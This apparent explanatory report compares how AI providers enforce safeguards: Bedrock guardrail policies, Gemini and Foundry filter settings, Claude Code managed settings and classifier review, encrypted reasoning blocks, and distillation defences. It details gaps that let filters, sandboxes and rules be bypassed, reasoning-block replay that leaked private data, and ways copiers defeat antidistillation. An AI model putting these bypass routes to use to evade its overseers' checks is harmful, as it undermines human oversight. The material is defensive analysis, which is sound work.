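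The EU instead sets expectations for the provider. Companies can use its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories commit to safety mitigations that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or further training that removes refusals. They must also consider how they release and distribute the model.

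The code does not specify how many hours or dollars of an attacker's effort a safeguard must withstand. Even so, a provider would struggle to justify relying on an optional request field to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. The same field might be acceptable as an addition to a server-side classifier. The code also addresses distribution, which matters for a model sold through several clouds.

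The code singles out the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Decoy tools are largely outside this requirement because they guard against copying a model, which is not on that list. A provider can reasonably accept a weaker safeguard for its trade secrets than for those risks.

Outsiders also need some documentation to judge whether a safeguard is robust. A 2022 study criticised the undocumented safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion and called for open design. A provider can keep classifier thresholds and current decoys private and still tell testers how the safeguard works. Testing with that knowledge gives a better estimate of how the safeguard will perform after a leak.

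## Controls that customers apply to themselves

An organisation that pays for access to a model often wants to limit what its own developers and applications do with it. An insurer may want to keep customers' bank details out of prompts, and a software company may want to stop a coding agent from reading the company's passwords. The organisation has good reason to leave these limits on because they protect it, but its developers have less reason to do so, since a filter can refuse harmless requests or break an application. A limit that depends on every developer's cooperation will therefore probably have gaps, even if nobody means any harm.

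### How Bedrock's filters became compulsory

On Amazon Bedrock, a guardrail is a set of filters that the customer configures. It can block harmful content, chosen topics or particular words, redact personal information, and check whether an answer fits the source material. The filters run on Bedrock's servers, but originally the client decided whether they ran, as with Claude Code's decoys. If the application didn't name a guardrail in its request, it received an unfiltered answer.

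In March 2025, AWS let administrators close this gap with an access rule. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes how an administrator can permit only model calls that name a particular guardrail. With this rule in place, the application still supplies the name, but Bedrock rejects any call that omits it or names a different guardrail.

Administrators have to add this condition to every permission that allows model calls, and they can easily miss one. The monitoring company Datadog sells an automated check for such mistakes. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* warns that callers can bypass the guardrails if the condition is missing. The check also fails any policy that allows all Bedrock actions, or all AWS actions, without the condition. A broad permission granted years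 ago for another purpose can therefore let whoever holds it skip the filter.

Under the central policy, which became generally available on 3 April 2026, the application doesn't have to name a guardrail. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), an administrator specifies a guardrail once, in the organisation's management account, and Bedrock applies it to every model call from the accounts the policy covers.

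### One request under each arrangement

Suppose an insurer has a guardrail that blocks any prompt or answer containing a bank account number. One of its applications sends a model a customer's letter to summarise, and the letter contains an account number. The developer has forgotten about the guardrail, so the request doesn't specify it.

When the setting is optional, Bedrock passes the letter to the model and returns a summary that may repeat the number. No error appears, and the insurer may not find out until an audit.

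The access rule makes Bedrock refuse the request. When the developer adds the guardrail's name and tries again, the guardrail blocks the letter. Naming a more lenient guardrail wouldn't work, because the name has to match the one in the rule.

Under the central policy, Bedrock adds the insurer's guardrail to the original request and blocks the letter. The developer doesn't have to know the guardrail exists. An old application that nobody maintains gets the same protection as a new one.

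| What the application sends | Optional setting | Access rule | Central policy |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No guardrail | No filtering | Refusal | The insurer's guardrail applies |
| The insurer's guardrail | It applies | It applies | It applies |
| A more lenient guardrail | Only the lenient one applies | Refusal | Both apply |
| No guardrail, in a region that the insurer forgot to set up | No filtering | Refusal | No filtering |

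### The details that decide whether the policy holds

AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains the set-up, but the guide dates from the preview period, so some details may have changed. The administrator first publishes a numbered version of the guardrail, which nobody can edit, and the policy refers to that version. Otherwise, somebody with access to the guardrail could remove its filters without changing the policy. By default, AWS also refuses to delete a guardrail that a policy is using. However, improvements to the guardrail don't take effect until the administrator publishes another version and updates the policy.

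If the organisation, the account and the request each specify a guardrail, Bedrock enforces all three, and the strictest setting wins wherever they overlap. Let *B*ₒ, *B*ₐ and *B*ᵣ be the sets of texts that the organisation's, the account's and the request's guardrails would block. Bedrock then blocks their union:

*B* = *B*ₒ ∪ *B*ₐ ∪ *B*ᵣ

The developer controls only *B*ᵣ, and *B* always contains everything in *B*ₒ, so a request can add restrictions but can't remove any. AWS can therefore keep the request setting, which is useful for applications with special needs, without letting it weaken the organisation's policy.

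Wrongful blocks also add up across guardrails. If three guardrails each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. AWS also charges for each enforced guardrail and counts the filtering against the quota of the account that makes the call, so a central security team that enforces guardrails can use up another team's quota.

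Tags can undermine the union because they change which text Bedrock examines. Applications can mark part of a prompt for filtering, perhaps to avoid checking fixed instructions. If the policy applies these tags, the insurer's developer could leave the customer's letter outside the marked part. The guardrail would still check the answer, but the account number in the letter would already have reached the model.

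Administrators can prevent this by setting the "input_tags" option to "ignore", as AWS advises. But the sample policy directly below that advice sets the option to "honor", and so does the sample in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*. An administrator who copied either sample would enforce a guardrail that developers could partly avoid.

The administrator also has to create a guardrail in each AWS region (a group of data centres) that the organisation uses, and name each one in the policy. If the insurer sets up Virginia and Frankfurt but forgets Tokyo, calls to Tokyo go through unfiltered, with no error message. The access rule doesn't have this gap, since it refuses any request without the right guardrail. An organisation could keep both the policy and the access rule, although its applications would still have to name a guardrail. It could also block the regions it doesn't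 use.

An incorrect or malformed guardrail identifier causes the opposite problem. It makes every Bedrock call fail across the part of the organisation that the policy covers, according to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, and the administrator will learn of the mistake quickly. But one mistyped character could stop an insurer's fraud checks, customer chat and internal search at once. AWS recommends starting with a few accounts, checking which policy has taken effect there, and monitoring for alerts about invalid policies.

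A central policy can cause failures even when the identifiers are correct. Guardrails don't support embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. In the preview version, calls to those models returned an error once a central policy applied. A guardrail that included automated reasoning, a feature that checks factual claims by formal logic, also caused errors. An organisation that tested the policy only on a chatbot could therefore break its search system when it extended the policy to everyone.

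Even a compulsory filter that is set up perfectly will let some harmful content through. AWS says that its guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images. The policy also covers only calls to models on Bedrock. Customers can use the same filters with models elsewhere, but the application has to send the text to the filter, which makes the protection optional again.

### What callers can change at Google and Microsoft

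Google's *Safety settings* lists five filter categories that callers of the Gemini API can adjust: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and attempts to bypass the filters. For each category, a request can specify whether to block content with a high, medium or low probability of being unsafe, or turn the filter off. Callers don't need Google's approval to leave the filters off. From Gemini 2.5 onwards, the filters are off by default because Google considers the models' own behaviour sufficient for most uses.

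The thresholds are based on how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher for probability than "The robot slashed me up", even though a reader may find the second sentence more severe. A developer who blocks only high-probability content could therefore let through severe content that has a lower probability score.

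Callers cannot adjust Google's core protections. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms they cover. Google also blocks answers that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers. Separating these protections from the adjustable settings is sensible, because a video game developer can reasonably decide how violent the dialogue should be, but shouldn't decide whether the model helps someone build a weapon.

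The same guide is written for Firebase, Google's toolkit for mobile and web apps. Developers put the adjustable settings in the app's code, and Google's servers run the filters using the thresholds that the app sends. The core protections apply whatever the thresholds are. If a company chooses the strictest thresholds for a children's homework app, they apply to a child who uses the app normally, but somebody who modifies the app could send weaker ones. To prevent that, the company could route requests through its own server and set the thresholds there.

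Microsoft limits how far customers can relax its content filters. The main filters on Microsoft Foundry cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. By default, they block content of medium or high severity in both prompts and answers. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can make these filters stricter or relax them to block only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or to have it label content without blocking it.

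Only "managed customers" can apply, and the guide, which covers an older version of Foundry's website, says customers can't currently become one. Customers can turn off some other filters without approval, including those that detect jailbreaks and copyrighted text. If they do, they may lose the legal cover Microsoft offers against copyright claims.

Within those limits, a request can still change which filters apply. Microsoft documents a header that selects a different filter configuration for a single call. This configuration replaces the one the administrator assigned to the model, whereas on Bedrock a guardrail in the request adds to the central one. The header can select only an existing configuration, and creating one requires a senior role, so an organisation with only strict configurations is fairly safe. But if an administrator creates a lenient one for testing and forgets to delete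 it, a production application could presumably select it.

Foundry's agents, which can call tools as well as answer questions, raise the same problem. If an agent has its own guardrail, Foundry applies that guardrail instead of the model's. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail checks for violence in the user's messages and the final answer, but not in tool calls or their results. Foundry then leaves those calls and results unchecked, even if the model's guardrail covers them.

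Microsoft lets organisations set minimum filters for a whole subscription, the unit in which customers buy and manage Azure services. It describes a policy that scans the organisation's models and reports any whose filters fall below the minimum, so that somebody can fix them. Administrators can exempt test systems and older applications that cannot meet the new requirements. The scan checks the filters assigned to each model, so it probably wouldn't detect a request that replaced those filters for one call.

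A document or email can contain hidden instructions meant to take control of a model. Microsoft offers a filter against this on Foundry, but it is off by default. Even after the customer turns it on, the application has to mark which part of the prompt is the document, and if the developer forgets the marks, the filter doesn't check that text. On Bedrock, a developer can also exclude text from filtering by using tags.

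| Service | What a request can change | What needs approval | What stays fixed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Bedrock with a central policy | It can add guardrails, and can exempt text if the policy honours tags | Changing the policy, which the organisation's administrators control | The settings in a published guardrail version |
| Gemini API | Thresholds in five categories, including off | None of the adjustable settings | Protections against core harms |
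| Microsoft Foundry | It can select another existing configuration | Turning off the four main filters, which Microsoft must approve | A minimum level for those filters, unless Microsoft approves otherwise |

### Rules on developers' machines

Organisations can use Claude Code's managed settings to control the program on their developers' machines. These settings can forbid commands, protect files, restrict the choice of model or turn off the mode that skips permission prompts, and they normally override the developer's own settings. They can help prevent accidents that filters on a model's traffic can't, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong folder on a laptop.

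Organisations can deliver these settings in two main ways. Administrators on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can enter them in a web console, and Claude Code downloads them from Anthropic's servers. Or the organisation can install them on each machine, usually with the device-management software its IT department already uses to configure laptops.

Claude Code receives the rules from a setting on Anthropic's server but applies them on the developer's laptop. Anthropic calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and warns that a user on an unmanaged device can bypass it without administrator rights.

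Claude Code downloads the settings when it starts and checks for updates every hour. It saves a copy so that developers can keep working if the network fails. A developer can edit the saved copy, but the next successful download replaces it. A developer who also controls the network connection may be able to delay that download.

Anthropic explains that Claude Code holds back the saved copy's values for network proxies, server addresses and credentials until the server has confirmed them. Otherwise, a false address in the saved copy could send the next download to the wrong server, which could then confirm the false address.

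On first launch, Claude Code has no saved copy of the settings. When developers sign in at startup, it waits up to five seconds for the settings to download. Otherwise, or if the five seconds run out, the session opens while the download continues, so for a short time no downloaded settings apply. If the download fails, Claude Code shows a warning and continues without the settings.

Administrators can instead choose to fail closed, which means Claude Code won't start unless it can download fresh settings. This option becomes part of the saved copy of the settings, so it also applies to later launches. To cover the first launch, the organisation has to install it through device management. The drawback is that developers can't start Claude Code when they can't reach Anthropic's server. Anthropic can also impose a similar requirement itself on some Team and Enterprise accounts.

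| What happens at startup | Default behaviour | With the fail-closed option |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The download succeeds | The new settings apply | The new settings apply |
| It fails, and there is a saved copy | The saved settings apply | Claude Code exits |
| It fails, and there is no saved copy | Claude Code starts without the downloaded settings | Claude Code exits, if device management installed the option |
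| Claude Code skips the download because of the chosen provider or address | It starts without waiting for settings | It starts without waiting for settings |

The last row describes the most serious weakness. The fail-closed option takes effect only when Claude Code attempts a download, and Claude Code skips the download if the developer's machine is set to use Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS or a custom address. An administrator can't correct that setting from Anthropic's console because, as Anthropic points out, the correction would have to arrive through the skipped download.

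Credentials can cause the same gap by accident. A company may have one account for Claude's Team plan and another for the metered API, and Anthropic treats them as separate organisations. An automated job that uses the API account's key won't receive the rules the administrator wrote for the Team plan.

Companies that use a cloud platform can deliver the settings through Anthropic's self-hosted gateway instead. A client signed in to that gateway generally exits if it can't fetch the settings at startup. But on both routes, a session that has already started can continue under old rules if an hourly update fails.

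### Why device management is stronger

Device management has two advantages over the download. The operating system can stop ordinary users from editing the settings, and the settings are already on the machine when Claude Code first starts, whichever model provider the developer has chosen. A developer with administrator rights on the machine can still change the settings, but Anthropic notes that device-management software can reinstall them on a schedule, which limits how long a change lasts.

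Rules installed on a laptop don't reach sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, so an organisation may need both device management and the download. Combining them can go wrong, because Claude Code normally uses only the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting, and the download ranks above device management. Suppose a company uses device management to stop Claude from reading its password files, and an administrator later uses the web console to add an announcement about planned maintenance. Claude Code then takes its policy from the console and ignores most of the installed rules, including the one about password files. It shows no warning, although a status command lists the sources it skipped.

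Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to set Claude Code to combine the sources. It then merges lists of rules and uses the strictest value for settings that lock something. This resembles Bedrock's union, but Bedrock combines guardrails automatically, while Claude Code combines sources only if an administrator turns the option on. The merged lists include permitted actions, so a careless entry in one source can loosen the combined policy.

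Claude Code handles damaged settings more cautiously. It refuses to start if an installed settings file is invalid. If it can't read a list of forbidden actions, it also withholds the permissions set alongside that list, so they don't take effect without their restrictions. However, if the operating system denies Claude Code access to the file, the session starts without the file's rules. Claude Code also ignores a damaged minimum-version requirement. Anthropic describes that as deliberate, presumably because a typo could otherwise lock out every developer.

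Claude Code added these protections gradually. Before version 2.1.282, it dropped some damaged restrictions that it now treats as in force. A developer running an older version therefore has weaker rules than the administrator might expect, even when their settings files are identical.

Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict a developer who calls the model from another tool. To limit what every tool can do, an organisation needs controls on its credentials, its network or the systems the tools connect to.

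### Forbidding a command or restricting the network

An organisation that wants to stop Claude from sending data to outside websites could, for example, forbid curl, a common program for transferring data. Claude Code compares this rule with the text of Claude's command. Anthropic warns that the rule doesn't match if Claude refers to curl by its full file path or runs it from inside another command. Claude could also send the data with a different program.

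The other option is to restrict the connection itself. Claude Code can run commands inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and websites they can reach. An administrator can list the permitted websites and stop developers from adding more. The sandbox then blocks connections to any other site, however Claude wrote the command.

A text rule can still catch ordinary mistakes, and its error message is easy to understand. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that rules forbidding an action apply in every mode, even the one that otherwise skips permission prompts. But to block a command completely, the administrator has to anticipate every way to write it. A list of permitted websites avoids this problem because it blocks every site that isn't on it.

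The sandbox runs on the developer's laptop, so it can't reliably restrain a developer who controls the machine. It can restrain Claude much better, because Claude acts only through the commands that Claude Code lets it run. A control on the laptop can therefore be enough for an organisation worried about an overeager agent, but one worried about a dishonest developer should block the connection on the company network instead.

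### A review that the user can switch off

Users at first had to choose auto mode, which includes a classifier review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on three of its paid plans would use it by default from 14 August 2026. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan and platform, so the review now covers many people who never chose it.

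Anthropic says the classifier is meant to catch dangerous actions that don't match what the user wanted. By default, it blocks actions such as permanently destroying files that existed before the session, sending sensitive data to outside services and changing a live system. It also takes account of what the user has said. If the user tells Claude not to publish changes yet, the classifier will block an attempt to publish them. That instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

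Claude Code requests this review from the server by sending a field called "safeguards" with a matching header. The decoys worked in a similar way, but Claude Code handles a missing review much better. If the server doesn't review the session, perhaps because a gateway removed the field, Claude Code sends separate requests to a classifier. If the server is reviewing the session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks that action. It can also block an action if other software on the machine changed it after the review.

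Users can turn off the server's review with an environment variable, but Claude Code then goes back to sending separate classifier requests. To avoid the classifier entirely, users have to leave auto mode and either approve actions themselves or use the mode that skips nearly all checks. Anthropic recommends that mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine.

Giving users this choice is reasonable when they would bear the consequences. A developer testing Claude in a disposable container loses little if Claude deletes everything there, and the classifier might interrupt the work for no benefit. Unlike a copier dealing with the decoy field, the user also has no motive to remove this field secretly, so a client-side request suits this safeguard.

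An employer may not want a developer to skip checks if Claude can reach a shared database or publish code to customers. It can use managed settings to disable the mode that skips them, but those settings have the weaknesses described above. It would do better to give the developer's account only the access it needs and set the code repository to reject unreviewed changes. Those limits still apply if the developer turns off the classifier or uses a different tool.

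## Hiding the model's reasoning from those who would copy it

A provider has to send its answers to customers, but it can hold back the reasoning that produced them. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude finds that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. In its working, it divides 1071 by 462, leaving 147, then divides 462 by 147, leaving 21, and then shows that 21 divides 147 exactly. A student model trained on this working gets a method to imitate that also solves other pairs of numbers, rather than just the number 21.

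Researchers call this written-out working a reasoning trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which tens of thousands of traces were enough to give a student model comparable reasoning ability. Traces can also contain private information, such as a customer's data or instructions an app's developer wanted to keep from users.

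Anthropic noted in its 2025 documentation that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning to customers, while the newer Claude 4 models returned a summary written by a separate model. Today no setting returns the raw reasoning, and recent Claude models omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it. The customer pays for all the reasoning tokens either way.

### A locked copy that the client carries

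Anthropic can't simply discard the reasoning after each response, because Claude may need it again. Suppose Claude is fixing a failing test and decides, after long reasoning, to open a particular file. The client fetches the file and sends it back with the rest of the conversation. If the earlier reasoning were gone, Claude would have to work out again why it wanted the file.

As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, providers send the client an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the client returns with its next request. They do this instead of storing the reasoning on their own servers because many API conversations have no lasting session there, and customers with zero data retention don't want the provider to keep anything. Anthropic sends the encrypted copy in a thinking block, the part of the response reserved for reasoning, alongside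 any summary. When the block comes back, the server decrypts the copy and gives Claude the full text. Anthropic gives the same protection to the progress notes that recent Claude models write between tool calls. This is similar to the connector-text summaries in the leaked code, but the client no longer has to request the protection.

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which does two jobs. It turns the text into a string that nobody can read without the key, and it adds a tag, a short value that reveals whether anyone has changed the string. If *K* is the provider's secret key and *r* is the reasoning, the client receives an unreadable string *c* and a tag *t*:

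(*c*, *t*) = *Encrypt*(*K*, *r*)

The client can store this pair and send it back. If it changes a single character of either part, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the block.

This key stays on the provider's servers, unlike any key behind Claude Code's leaked hash, so a copier can't get it by taking the client apart.

Green's inspection of blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic fits this description. The unreadable part grew when the model reasoned longer, and any change to it caused an error. Anthropic calls the field that contains the encrypted copy "signature", but Green found no sign of an ordinary digital signature in it.

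### Genuine blocks in the wrong place

A valid tag shows that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it, but not which conversation the block belongs to. Over a weekend in May 2026, Green tested what happened when a client returned an unaltered block outside its original conversation. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs accepted blocks from other conversations and other accounts. OpenAI's API, unlike Anthropic's, also accepted a block from one of the company's models in a conversation with another. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers' reasoning.

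The server could have accepted a block without the model using it, and in most of Green's trials the replayed block had no visible effect. In one trial, though, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one account. When Green replayed the resulting block in a new conversation in a second account, the answer included the same number, which nobody had mentioned in that conversation.

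The practical danger seemed limited. When Green told the model to keep information from the user, it mostly did, even after the block was moved to a new conversation. Green also warned app developers that a malicious user who could insert blocks into an app's conversation might make the model behave unpredictably.

Encryption also doesn't hide how long the reasoning is. Green could infer a secret in an app's instructions one bit at a time from the size of the blocks, or just from the time the model took to reply. The demonstration used 80 trials for a single byte (eight bits). Changing the encryption wouldn't solve this, because some reasoning takes the model longer.

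Green reported the findings to both companies. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them, and Green sent the scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green accepted that as reasonable, but still recommended that blocks not work outside the session and account that produced them.

People later recovered hidden reasoning by changing the context around it. Anthropic now says this technique is common in large-scale distillation, and has adopted much of what Green recommended.

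### Tying a block to its conversation

Anthropic calls its response preserved thinking. According to the company's support article *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that a thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tool definitions and earlier messages that produced it.

Cryptographers have a standard tool for this, called associated data. It is information that the block doesn't hide but that goes into the calculation of the tag. Anthropic has not published its construction, so this formula is only an illustration:

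(*c*, *t*) = *Encrypt*(*K*, *r*, *A*)

Here *A* consists of the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages. The client already has all of these, since it wrote or received them. When the block comes back, the server assembles *A*′ from the request it has just received:

*Decrypt*(*K*, *c*, *t*, *A*′) = *r* if *A*′ = *A*, and an error otherwise

Suppose Claude produces a block after the customer's second message. Adding a third message doesn't change *A* for that block, so the block still works. Changing one word in the first message does change *A*, so that block and every later one fail.

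The real system is probably more complicated, because it also checks which model, and sometimes which account, the block came from. A changed conversation normally causes an error, but if the block came from the wrong model or account, the server leaves it out and still answers the request.

The model check lets Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 read each other's blocks and, on some platforms, those of several less capable models, but no other model can read theirs. Anthropic wants to stop reasoning from moving to less capable models with weaker safeguards. A customer who switches from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 mid-task therefore loses the use of Fable's reasoning, but regains it after switching back if the client has kept the blocks.

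The account check prevents anyone who receives a leaked transcript from using its blocks to expose private reasoning. It also makes it harder for copiers to move transcripts to a new account after Anthropic has banned the old one. Separately, Anthropic's API can leave out blocks from another account that is no longer in good standing, even on some models without the full account check.

Anthropic introduced the conversation check in phases, starting with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse in new accounts. On Anthropic's newest models, the check applies to all accounts.

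| Models | Conversation check, accounts created since 31 August | Conversation check, older accounts | Account check |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |

Because the rollout is phased, copiers who obtain older accounts can still change earlier parts of a conversation on four of the six models. Older accounts may therefore now be worth more to resellers than new ones. Anthropic also doesn't apply the conversation check to earlier models such as Opus 5. But a copier who wants the newest models' reasoning faces both checks, however old the account is.

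These checks also apply on cloud platforms, where the decoy tools did not. The conversation check covers Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, although the platforms don't all offer the same models. This coverage is important because a customer can obtain some blocks on Bedrock and return them through Anthropic's own API. On models with the account check, that works only if the accounts are linked.

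The meaning of "account" depends on the platform. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* (the developer guide, not the support article of the same title) defines it as the customer's organisation on Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS, the Anthropic-managed Google service and Foundry, the AWS account on Bedrock, and the Google Cloud project on the Google-managed service. Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same parent organisation on its own platform, and accounts in the same AWS or Google Cloud organisation, so a company with several AWS accounts can usually move a conversation between them without losing the reasoning.

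The only choice left to the client is whether to have the server drop mismatched blocks instead of returning an error. If the server drops them, Claude answers without the reasoning, and if it returns an error, Claude doesn't answer, so a copier gains nothing by changing the setting.

### What honest developers have to change

Many ordinary apps edit earlier parts of a conversation. The most common reason is probably compaction, in which an app shortens a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary. Other apps add reminders to earlier messages or change the list of tools as a task develops.

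Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant puts the latest stock levels into the system prompt before every request. The first request works, but by the second the stock levels have changed, so the block from the first response no longer matches and the API returns an error. The shop can have the server drop such blocks, but Claude may then repeat reasoning that the shop has already paid for. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase output tokens, and recommends it only as a stopgap. Dropping a block also changes the prompt from that point onward, so the server can reuse less of its cache.

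It is better to add the new stock levels at the end of the conversation. Anthropic has also released test versions of two features that replace common edits. One shortens old messages on the server while keeping recent ones word for word, and the other adds or removes tools without changing earlier messages. OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API, advises developers moving to Fable 5.1 to replace the reminders they insert on every turn with temporary system messages. Following this advice may save developers money, because a conversation that only grows is easier to cache.

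Removing sensitive text is harder. If a user pastes a password into an early message and the app later deletes it, the developer must also delete every thinking block after the password appeared, because those blocks may repeat it and would fail the check anyway. Claude then continues without that reasoning. A company gateway that removes personal data from requests could cause the same problem if it redacts an old message differently from one request to the next.

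Users of Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps don't have to change anything, because Anthropic has already updated those products. Makers of independent coding tools have to update their own. This gives Anthropic's client a modest advantage, even though the rule applies to all API users.

### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI and Google also withhold their models' full reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists both, along with Anthropic, among providers that hide it or replace it with shorter summaries. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of about 592 tokens, and that the full reasoning was typically about four times as long. The API also reports the number of reasoning tokens for billing, so customers can tell roughly how much reasoning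 is hidden.

In Green's tests, OpenAI's encrypted blocks were more portable than Anthropic's, because they worked across models as well as accounts. OpenAI may have tightened its checks since May. Green did not test Google. Anthropic's published rules are stricter than the behaviour Green observed at either company, and customers can use them to plan. Without published rules, developers have to test whether a block will still work after they change accounts or models.

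### Copying from the answers and summaries

Preserved thinking protects only the hidden part of the response. Customers still receive the answer and can usually get a summary of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a copier could learn from these alone. They trained one model to write plausible reasoning from a question and answer, with or without a summary, then trained a student model on the reconstructed reasoning. The reconstruction doesn't have to match the original, as long as it helps the student.

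Their most informative test used DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model whose actual reasoning is available for comparison. The copier had R1's answers to 10,000 questions and a helper model, much weaker than R1, to use in learning how to reconstruct reasoning. The students were Qwen, with 7 billion parameters, and Llama, with 8 billion. The table gives the students' percentage scores on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

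| Training material | Qwen | Llama |
| :- | -: | -: |
| None | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| R1's answers and summaries of its reasoning | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Reasoning reconstructed from answers | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning reconstructed from answers and summaries | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| R1's actual reasoning | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Training Qwen directly on the answers made it worse. Training it on R1's actual reasoning raised its score by 15.4 points over the untrained model, while reasoning reconstructed from answers and summaries raised it by 8.0 points, and reasoning reconstructed from answers alone by 1.4. Llama gained about as much from reasoning reconstructed with summaries as from the real reasoning, but nothing from reasoning reconstructed without them.

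In this test, most of what the copier could recover depended on the summaries. The test covered only one benchmark and two small student models, and Zhang and colleagues had to generate the summaries with another model. But Allouah and colleagues also found that student models recovered some capability from the summaries of commercial models, without reconstructing anything.

Recent Claude models omit summaries of their reasoning by default, but any customer, including a copier, can turn them on with a request field. This weakens the case for treating the omission as a safeguard. To deny copiers the summaries, Anthropic would have to withhold them on the server, at least from accounts it distrusts. Honest customers would then find it harder to check how Claude reached an answer.

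Zhang and colleagues also copied from GPT-5.4 mini, whose real reasoning they could not see. Collecting 10,000 responses cost $173.28, not counting the hardware for training. With the weak helper model, training on the reconstructed reasoning raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 3.3 points, from 28.3% to 31.6%. Training on the helper's own reasoning lowered the score to 19.7%, so comparing the two trained versions overstates the gain. GPT-5.4 mini scored 85.1%.

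With R1 as the helper, Qwen reached 43.7%. It reached the same score when trained on R1's own reasoning, so on this benchmark the copier didn't need GPT-5.4 mini. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen scored 76.0% when trained on the reconstruction and 72.2% when trained on R1's reasoning. Its mathematics score also rose with more data, from 67.0% with 5,000 responses to 80.8% with 15,000.

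The results for coding were weaker. Qwen scored 28.9% on a programming benchmark both before and after training on the R1-based reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reconstructed reasoning was too mathematical in style. Their study shows that copying is still possible when reasoning is hidden, but not that a copier could cheaply reproduce a leading coding model this way.

### Altering the reasoning so that it teaches less

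Some researchers want to let customers read the reasoning but make it less useful for training. Ding and colleagues' method, PART, removes expressions such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from each trace and puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. People can still follow the reordered reasoning, but a model generates text in order, so one that learns this pattern has to state its conclusions before working through the steps that would help it get them right.

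Removing "Hmm" helps because a student changes most when the next token in the text is one it gave a low probability. If the student gave that token probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 for *p* = 0.9 but about 4.6 for *p* = 0.01. Ding and colleagues found that expressions of self-talk tend to have low probabilities, so they have an outsized effect on training even though they give a human reader almost no information.

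PART lowered the scores of every student in the main experiments. A student with 32 billion parameters fell from 54.17 to 46.88 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. That is a difference of about two of the competition's 30 problems, although the researchers averaged 16 attempts at each. The same student's average across four benchmarks fell from 69.76 to 63.65. A 7-billion-parameter student's loss grew with more data, and its score fell from 56.06 to 43.60 with about 114,000 traces. It scored 49.93 with only 17,000 original traces, so collecting more altered traces would not easily make up the loss.

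In 124 comparisons by 31 participants, most judged PART's rewritten trace about as informative as the original, and they clearly preferred it to a summary. The rewriting added about 4% to the computation. But the 32-billion-parameter student still learned a great deal from the altered traces, so a provider that now hides its reasoning would give copiers more material by switching to PART.

Ding and colleagues tested PART only against a copier who trained on the altered traces as they were, not one who adapted to the defence, for example by cleaning up the traces first. PART's changes are easy to recognise, since a simple count of self-talk expressions separated altered traces from originals with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Ding and colleagues present this as an advantage because it might help a provider identify a model trained on its output. It would also let a copier see that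 the provider had altered the traces.

### What happens when the copier adapts

An earlier defence, antidistillation sampling, steers the model as it writes towards words that should make its text less useful for training another model, called the student. Its inventors reported that a student could lose about 40% of its accuracy while the original model lost about 20%.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a more active copier. The defence often produced repetitive passages, and removing them before training recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without any extra requests to the model. When the copier could also make twice as many requests as there were questions, and retry questions the model had answered wrongly, the student regained almost all of its lost accuracy at the three weakest of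 the defence's five settings.

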